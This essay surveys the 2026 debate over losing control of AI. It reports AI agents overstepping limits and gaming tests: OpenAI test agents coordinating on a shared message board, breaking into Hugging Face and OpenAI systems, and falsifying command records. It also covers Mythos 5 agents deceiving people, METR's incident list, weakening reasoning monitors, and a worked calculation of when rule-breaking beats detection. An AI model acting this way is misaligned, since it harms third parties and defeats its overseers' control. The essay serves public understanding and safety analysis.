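# Loss of control over AI: a serious concern or a distraction from human and social problems?

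## What the two sides disagree about

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act without anyone effectively directing them, and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Many AI researchers, including senior staff at the companies that build the most capable systems, regard it as a serious danger, and some think it could end in human extinction. Some critics do not find the danger credible. Others say that discussing it diverts effort from harms AI already causes, or that it lets companies and governments blame machines for their own choices.

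The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about losing control over AI decades ago. The report drew on more than 100 experts, who still differ widely on how likely loss of control is. They disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, how the systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

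### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human direction. A system that finds a flight, logs in to the airline's site and pays for the ticket is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It requires neither malice nor great intelligence. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a goal that fitted every training example but differed from the one the researchers intended. It was misaligned, but nobody had lost control of it, because anyone could have switched it off.

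Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Loss of control over AI could lead to such an outcome. So could misuse, such as a person using an obedient AI system to design a pandemic virus. Present harms are damage that AI systems already cause or help cause, such as wrongful decisions, discrimination, surveillance, fraud and harm to vulnerable users. These harms may be large or small.

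### Two definitions of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They treat the everyday failures of today's systems separately, as reliability problems. Their definition includes cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. Their glossary, however, keeps the 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which leaves it uncertain whether those cases count.

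Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use a scale instead in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025). They reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost in dollars. They placed these twelve on two logarithmic axes: severity (how many people the event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A loss of one dollar scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, where they place existential catastrophe, scores 100. They set a lower boundary at $1.4 billion, or about 62 points. This is a threshold the US Department of Homeland Security set in 2011 for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. The boundaries at $1.4 billion and $550 trillion divide the scale into three grades.

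| Grade | Meaning | Example | Does the 2026 report's definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | A coding system wipes a company's production database after an instruction to change nothing | No |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | A system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl while people struggle to remove it | Yes, if regaining control is extremely costly |
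| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent damage | Human extinction | Yes, since nobody is left to regain control |

Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as true loss of control. The cheapest of their twelve scenarios would cost about $30 billion, far above the boundary, and they fear that using the term more loosely would encourage false alarms. A wiped database may be an early warning of loss of control, but neither definition counts it as an instance.

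The definitions are harder to reconcile for the most severe outcomes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the threshold definition, notes that permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive in a marginal position. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain, so that outcome has no settled place on their scale. The scale is also less precise than it looks because they used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. A short, deadly disaster and a slow, persistent one would appear at the same point on their graph if they cost the same.

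Sources also differ in which kinds of loss of control they cover. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. They set aside the passive kind, in which people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Showing that AI systems will not undermine human oversight therefore addresses only part of the concern.

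### Three criticisms that people run together

Some critics say loss of control is not credible, either because AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because people will notice dangerous behaviour and stop it in time. A second criticism, the distraction argument, is that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention, money or legislation away from present harms. A third is that stories about uncontrollable machines lead people to blame the technology rather than the institutions that build, sell and use it.

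An invented case shows how far apart these claims are. Suppose that a government agency uses an AI system to screen benefit claims, and that the system wrongly cuts off thousands of families. The same government opens an office to study loss of control. The story could continue in any of these ways:

- AI systems never become able to escape control, so the office is studying a danger that does not exist. Its money came out of a defence research budget and would never have gone to checking benefit decisions. A court orders the agency to repay the families. The criticism about credibility is true and the other two are false.
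- The danger is real. To pay for the office, however, ministers closed the inspectorate that used to check benefit decisions. The court still orders the agency to repay. Here only the distraction argument is true.
- The danger is real and the inspectorate keeps its staff. But the agency's lawyers borrow the office's language about machines that nobody can direct, the court accepts it, and neither the agency nor its supplier pays anything. Only the criticism about blame is true.

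Each claim needs its own evidence. Whether the danger is credible depends on what AI systems can do and what people could do to stop them. Diversion would show up in budgets, news coverage and legislation, and misplaced blame in who is held liable when something goes wrong. The claims are related in one way, because moving money away from work on present harms would be a waste if there were no danger but might be justified if the danger were large. However, the size of the danger cannot show whether any diversion has taken place.

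Writers combine these criticisms freely. A September 2026 essay in Salon contains all three. It finds no hard evidence that today's language models will grow into systems that surpass people, and quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who believes the "machine-god narrative" exists to distract from autonomous weapons, climate damage and layoffs. It also quotes a colleague who wants the blame for AI's harms to rest with its creators. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, is more selective. It accepts that long-term risks deserve serious attention, but objects to multiplying a small probability of extinction by an enormous number of future lives, because the product will outweigh any present injustice, however well documented. Someone can share that objection and still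 think loss of control quite possible.

### From the 2023 statement to the Coxon resignation

The current dispute took shape in the spring of 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, began warning publicly about its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied on 15 May that experts had been warning for years about risks that were "real and here now". They asked the public to recognise when science fiction was being presented as science.

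Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the best-known warning. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement doesn't specify how AI could cause extinction, so a signatory could have been thinking of loss of control, an engineered pathogen, or both. In the same release, the center called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, a passage that critics of the statement seldom mention.

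The journal *Nature* responded in June with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That headline summarises the distraction argument. The editors closed by dismissing "fearmongering narratives" and asking for discussion of "actual risks", in effect also questioning whether the doomsday risk is credible.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected to both parts. Price is a philosopher, and Connelly directed a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. On credibility, they appealed to a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Their example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled the engineers who had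 warned about its seals. They conceded that the comparison was imperfect, since those engineers had designed the part that failed, while AI researchers were warning about systems that did not yet exist. The rule gives a reason to investigate the risk but cannot be used to estimate its size, and Price and Connelly did not claim that it could.

The argument reached a far larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on the first and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two colleagues publicly backed him.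 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that concern generally rises with seniority.

Within two days the post had more than 150 million views. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributes part of that reach to timing, since the public had recently learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Forlini also found the post vague, because Coxon had named no project to shut down, produced no documents and proposed no law. Other journalists made the same complaint. This complaint fits none of the three criticisms, because it concerns the evidence Coxon offered, and Forlini considers the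 underlying issue "incredibly serious".

Others suspected a sales pitch, reasoning that frightening claims raise a company's valuation and invite rules that suit it. Coxon replied, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. That is a fair defence of his own motives, but it doesn't address his former employer's. The resignation and the replies to it do show that some of the people closest to the technology are sincerely afraid. Outsiders had little means of checking whether those fears were justified, since the insiders had seen models that the public had not.

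### Camps that cross party lines

A week after Coxon's post, left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in President Trump's first term, spoke back to back at a conference in Washington. Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban the development of superintelligence and to pause advanced AI work until safety rules exist, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. Bannon wanted Trump to act by executive order instead. He had already signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a prohibition, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

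Sanders wants a treaty with Beijing, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital, The Straits Times reports in *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. Yet both take the danger seriously and blame a small group of very rich men for it, which is another example of how people can fear the technology and still hold its owners responsible.

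The critics are just as mixed. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a left-wing writer, told followers that "the risk isn't the software" but the "technofascists" who control it, and denied that superintelligence is coming. Common Dreams, which quotes her, also describes the technology optimists' argument that superintelligent systems could cure diseases, address climate change and end scarcity, so delay would postpone any such benefits.

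David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, calls the alarm a panic and warns that China would race ahead during any pause. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Sacks and the *Salon* essay both hold AI companies primarily responsible for making their products safe. He told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain how he would do this or "step aside", as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports. The *Salon* essay cites that responsibility as a reason to hold executives to account, while Sacks uses it to argue that the job belongs to companies rather than to government. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". His vice-president, JD Vance, told the companies that they should stop if they were building Frankenstein.

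## How an AI system could escape human control

The case for worrying about loss of control rests on an argument older than today's AI systems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. Stripped down, it has four steps:

1. An AI system is misaligned, because its makers specified its objective badly or because it learned the objective imperfectly.
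2. Resources, continued operation and freedom from correction would help the system achieve that objective, as they would help with almost any other.
3. The system becomes capable enough to get them.
4. The people overseeing it fail to notice, or notice and fail to stop it.

The conclusion needs all four, so a critic has to break only one.

### What the steps assume

Russell's example of a badly specified objective is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. AI systems have gone wrong in a similar way for years. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that played a boat-racing game and learned to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race, because hitting targets earned rewards.

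That boat harmed nobody, and most mismatches are equally harmless. The argument depends on some of them surviving testing and leading a system to do things people would object to. It also depends on the system pursuing its objective through many actions, as an AI agent does. Developers could prevent this by catching the mismatch before release, or by training systems to stop and ask when a task turns out to be unclear or impossible. OpenAI says it is now expanding that kind of training.

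Instrumental goals are goals that help achieve almost any other goal, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's objective unchanged. A system cannot finish any task if someone switches it off, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to avoid being switched off. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. It applies only to systems that consider their own situation when they plan. A chess program never resists being switched off, because it considers only the moves in the game.

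The forbidden means must also be worth the risk. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of finishing a job as instructed. Using a second computer without permission would raise that to 80%, but a supervisor might notice and cancel the job. If the chance of being noticed is 10%, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so breaking the rule improves its chances. If the chance of being noticed is 30%, its probability of success is only 56%, and it does better by following its instructions. The break-even point is 25%. Developers can therefore discourage rule-breaking by making detection likely, provided that the system expects it. They can also give the system short tasks with a definite end, or train it to stay within its permissions even when that means failing the task.

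The capability step of the traditional argument relies on an idea that I. J. Good published in 1965. A system able to improve its own intelligence could use each improvement to make further ones, and might soon become far more intelligent than people. Swoboda and colleagues explain that such a system could probably anticipate and counter attempts to regain control. Permanent loss of control may require a system that capable, but a temporary escape requires much less, since the system only has to get past the safeguards in place. The capability step fails if there are real limits on what AI can do, or if defences improve as fast as the systems do.

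Oversight requires people to notice a problem and stop it. It can fail because nobody is watching the relevant activity, because the people who see it don't recognise what it means, or because the system hides it. Working monitors, proper isolation and someone with the authority to halt a run would all help. Critics who expect people to have several chances to intervene mainly dispute that oversight would fail. Monitoring also affects whether rule-breaking is worth attempting, so multiplying four separately estimated probabilities won't give the overall risk.

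### Why the argument needs neither consciousness nor malice

None of the steps in this argument depends on an AI system having feelings. An objective here is whatever a system's choices reliably work towards, and researchers can study that by observing its behaviour, as they did when the agent in the coin experiment ran to the wrong place. Instrumental goals come from planning, in the way that a navigation program routes a driver around a closed road without disliking the road. Capability is what a system can do, and oversight depends mostly on people's actions.

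A system that cuts off its supervisors' access because the access slows its work could do as much damage as one that wants to hurt them, even if it has no attitude toward them at all. Researchers say that a system "wants" or "believes" something because the alternatives are clumsy. These words need to be read with caution, and so does what systems write about themselves. One agent in the July incident wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered that it could reach others, but that text doesn't establish whether it felt anything.

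### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the most detailed account of how the agents behaved.

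The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task gave an agent a piece of software with a specified weakness and told it to retrieve a hidden string of characters using only that weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to crack this way, which they had not intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of those that later joined the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

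On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents shared, and it posted a request for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden string for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the string. They spent the next several days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's grader did not include.

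The effort became quite organised. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. But coordination was sometimes poor. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead with it.

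Agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for records of other test runs stored there, which might show how the grader worked. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents gained control of some of the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period joined in the attack, and about 700 took part overall.

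Many of the agents wrote that this was outside their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it too, and concluded, "We should continue." A few refused. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of these agents went on to do it.

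Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to OpenAI, agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

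### What the investigators could and could not establish

The agents' motives are inferred from what they wrote. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives, and the model tagged 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions, but it also found that many already had the right answer and carried on because of the grader they imagined. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing mark, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

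Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The company set the dates they could study and agreed on seven questions, one of which it had added itself, about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Several important matters fell outside the agreement:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
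- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cuts they mention in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the main research model themselves. They took no payment, but they estimate that their free access to OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

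The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. They noticed no lies from it but doubt they would have caught any. About 7% of the transcripts were themselves misleading, because agents had made a command appear to do something it had not done. The cases the investigators found were small trials, intended to fool the automated grader rather than people.

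The size of the message board is well established because the investigators had a copy of the board and could trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The account of why agents joined is more tentative. The investigators had to rely on a model involved in the attack, which also shows how difficult it has become to oversee agents working at this scale.

### Ordinary failure or early case

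One reading is that this was a familiar kind of security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

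Much of the evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's own account. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July did not know what those observations meant. They rebuilt the software store, erasing the old board as a side effect, and let the tests resume. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It calculates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, running the model with the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

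The set-up was also unusual because OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, had given many of them an impossible task, and had trained its models to work together in other settings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to this and similar incidents by calling for real-time oversight, plans for the unexpected and established security practice.

OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident a "warning shot", and there is a good case for that too. A faulty program usually repeats its fault until someone fixes it, whereas these agents looked for ways around each obstacle and shared what they found. After OpenAI wiped the first message board, a new set of agents built another within about a day of the tests restarting. They had no access to the erased messages, so the second board came from a tendency in the model rather than a plan carried over from the first group.

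Their behavior also fits the argument about instrumental goals. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a general interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, beyond any immediate use. OpenAI observed that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead collected access and information that might help the group. One agent prepared to tamper with the grading process but gave up after making the kind of calculation described earlier. It put the risk of failing its task at perhaps more than 20% and the possible benefit at less than 5%.

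These two readings are compatible. According to the argument, a system does damage when it has the wrong objective and oversight fails, so evidence that oversight was poor does not count against it. Evidence that ordinary safeguards eliminate the behaviour would count against it. A hundredfold reduction is impressive, but a company running tens of thousands of agents at once might still see some misbehave. Sceptics can fairly reply that the safeguards already existed and OpenAI had not applied them, but the question of who is responsible for that is separate from the question of what the agents would do without safeguards.

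### Evidence from other tests

Other companies have had similar incidents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Anthropic has disclosed two cases of unauthorised activity by its agents, and that Meta and Google have each disclosed an escape from a testing environment. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Carelessness at one company cannot explain all of these incidents, but they may have a common cause, because the same testing firm, Irregular, was evaluating the agents in several of them.

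The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In the most striking example, staff had set up a test wrongly, making it impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. AISI says this set off a security alert but did no damage. The case closely resembles the July incident, in which a model also persisted with an impossible task and tried to reach the systems behind the test.

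The institute later had a more serious incident of its own. During a routine test, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took sustained action against real people and organisations. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes the model inventing identities to persuade people to approve its actions and rewriting files to make them look harmless, without being told to do either. Researchers halted the test after about an hour. These agents tried to deceive people, whereas the agents in July had mostly tried to fool automated systems.

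METR had already been collecting smaller cases for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, including 21 in Anthropic's published safety reports, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. In 25 incidents the agent both exceeded its instructions and concealed something, and in five the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

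The list doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating, and because companies that publish more about their models will appear more often. But METR believes that most of the publicly documented cases happened in real use, so agents were exceeding their instructions outside artificial tests too. For the wider study, METR had access to internal models at four companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) goes further than the list, concluding that agents working inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

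Monitoring is the main reason for reassurance in all these cases, so it matters whether it will remain effective. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their visible reasoning reveals when asked to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning.

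This weakens the most comforting finding about July, that OpenAI's monitors would have caught the agents. They would have done so largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing. The agents put great effort into falsifying records of their actions but little into disguising their reasoning. The same monitors would have less evidence to detect if a model wrote down less.

In a letter that the British prime minister cited on 30 November, the institute said it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute believes AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but calls itself "highly uncertain" about this.

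### Lasting loss of control remains untested

The evidence from 2026 bears on every step of the argument, though unevenly.

| Step | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during training that contributed to its research model, and that training then reinforced it | How often such mismatches cause serious harm on ordinary tasks that a system is able to complete |
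| Instrumental goals | Agents collected credentials and access, sometimes without a specific use for them | Whether agents would protect their own operation or resist correction |
| Sufficient capability | Working together, agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's research systems | Whether they could keep that access against a determined effort to remove them |
| Failed oversight | OpenAI missed signs from late May onwards, and agents kept operating until July | Whether well-run monitoring would keep working on more capable models |

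Self-preservation is the instrumental goal that people find easiest to imagine, but the events of July offer surprisingly little evidence that AI agents will generally fight to stay switched on. Several agents knowingly ended their own runs. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and gave itself up to an experiment that might help the others. This is consistent with the argument for instrumental goals, which predicts that a system will keep itself running only when doing so serves its objective. These agents believed that their own tasks were lost and that the group could still benefit.

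There is no example of the most important outcome, in which people permanently lose control of an AI system. The July incident doesn't meet either definition of loss of control discussed earlier, because people regained control and doing so was not extremely costly. METR thinks that keeping a rogue deployment going against a high-priority effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities shown in its 44 incidents. That judgement is based on models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may be able to do more. The claim that people could never regain control still depends on reasoning about systems far more capable than these. Testing it directly would mean giving such a system a real chance to resist.

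About the closest evidence on record is how the agents reacted when Hugging Face revoked their access. One received an error message, assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its login no longer worked. Over the next six days, however, agents gained access to OpenAI's research cluster, and Wijk and colleagues could not study that period.

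## Reasons to doubt that control would be lost

Sceptics mostly dispute two of the four steps in the argument: that an AI system would become capable enough to escape control, and that people would fail to stop it. Those who dispute the latter often argue that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it could do catastrophic harm (the checkpoints argument).

### The checkpoints argument

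Four AI researchers, one of them a vice-president at Google, set out a detailed version in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, start from how species die out. One species destroys another by competing for its resources, by hunting it or by altering its environment, and today's AI can do none of these on its own. People build the data centres, run the power stations and make the chips. Laid out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

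1. An AI system could wipe out humanity only with physical means that no system has today.
2. It could get those means only through steps that people take, such as automating mines and factories or handing over weapons.
3. Those steps are slow and visible enough for people to recognise the danger.
4. Once people recognised it, they would stop.

Richards and colleagues conclude that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely and should not be a global priority, though they want some research on it to continue. Swoboda and colleagues list this as one of the three most popular arguments against existential risk from AI. They say such arguments appear mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, and that academics have rarely examined them.

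The first two premises are hard to dispute for now, but they concern extinction, and a system can escape control long before it could survive without people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed no factories or weapons, only computers that other people were already running. Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only extinction, and a system could still do a good deal of damage.

Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to protect humanity because it would depend on people as people depend on plants for oxygen. That dependence is a reason to expect the system to keep people alive while it needs them, but not to expect people to stay in charge, since human dependence on plants doesn't give plants control over people.

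### Who would decide, and what they would see

Whether people would really stop depends on who faces the decision, what they know at the time and what their rivals are doing.

| Checkpoint | Who decides | What they would see | What competition pushes them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a more capable system | The leaders of a few companies | Test results, which can miss abilities or aims | Train it before a rival does |
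| Giving it resources | AI companies, investors and data-centre owners | Growing demand for computing, whatever the system is pursuing | Expand early so as not to run short |
| Automating the economy | Thousands of firms, each for itself | Lower costs and faster work | Automate, or lose business to firms that do |
| Giving it weapons | Governments and armed forces | Results of exercises, and rumours about an enemy's programme | Match an enemy who might react faster |
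| Keeping the power to shut it down | Whoever runs the system | Logs and alerts, if anyone is watching | Avoid interruptions that cost money |

Companies sometimes withhold models they consider unsafe. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, reports that OpenAI decided after the July incident not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. That a business would make such a costly decision is some reason to doubt that control would be lost. But withholding a model from the public doesn't stop it from doing damage while the company is still testing it. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

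Richards and colleagues correctly point out that people have to build data centres, but people do so for ordinary commercial reasons and often before anyone knows which models will run there. A request for more computing looks much the same whether the model that will use it is safe or dangerous. Automation is the slowest of the five and probably the most reliable barrier to a system operating without people, since robots have to be manufactured and installed. Yet nobody can halt it, because each firm considers only its own savings.

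Richards and colleagues say that people should raise the alarm if governments build autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction. Armed forces around the world are already developing AI-powered autonomous weapons, as a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal notes. These are not weapons of mass destruction, so governments have not reached that point, but they are moving towards it for the reason given in the table.

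Britain's AI Security Institute halted its Mythos 5 test after about an hour, while OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents until after Hugging Face had made it public. People could still stop the system in both cases, but only the institute's staff quickly noticed that they needed to.

A system might also persuade people to do things for it. Richards and colleagues reply that society should treat this like phishing, by training people to resist it and developing software to detect it. These measures would be useful whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction, but they look weak against a superintelligence. Richards and colleagues have already supposed, for the sake of argument, that the system is better than people at almost any cognitive task, which would include persuasion.

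### Several chances may amount to one

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the number of checkpoints. Suppose there are five, and people have an 80% chance of catching a dangerous system at each. If the checkpoints are independent, the chance that the system gets past all of them is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the system hides its aims well enough to defeat every check. The overall chance of failure rises to just over 10%, and adding a sixth checkpoint of the same kind barely changes it. The argument therefore depends on whether the checks could all fail for the same reason, such as concealment or a race between companies.

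The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker also sees AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance against apocalypse, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical account of his quarrel with the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander, however, expects people to hand over the power themselves.

*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, describes how that might happen. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system behaves well until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers the land with factories, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the passage to show how far-fetched such stories are, and remarks that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, is only six weeks away. But the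 killing happens in mid-2030 in the story, so the arrival of 2027 won't refute it.

The story is easy to doubt as a prediction because it requires many specific events to happen in order. It is more useful as an objection to the third premise. People in the story pass every checkpoint willingly because everything they can see is good news. Defenders of the checkpoints argument need a reason to think people would detect such a system, and the number of steps doesn't provide one.

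### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker and Alexander began arguing in public in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined, saying that such events reward clever put-downs, and instead gave his arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called most of the doomsday scenarios "preposterous". Alexander then replied on his blog.

Pinker first argues that these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. In a 2022 exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he mocked the idea that intelligence is "some all-powerful elixir". *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* quotes his prediction that machines will probably always beat people at some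 challenges and not at others.

An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, compares intelligence to beauty, which people judge but cannot measure. It points out that a machine can pass the bar exam without being fit to practise law, because the exam mainly tests recall and lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

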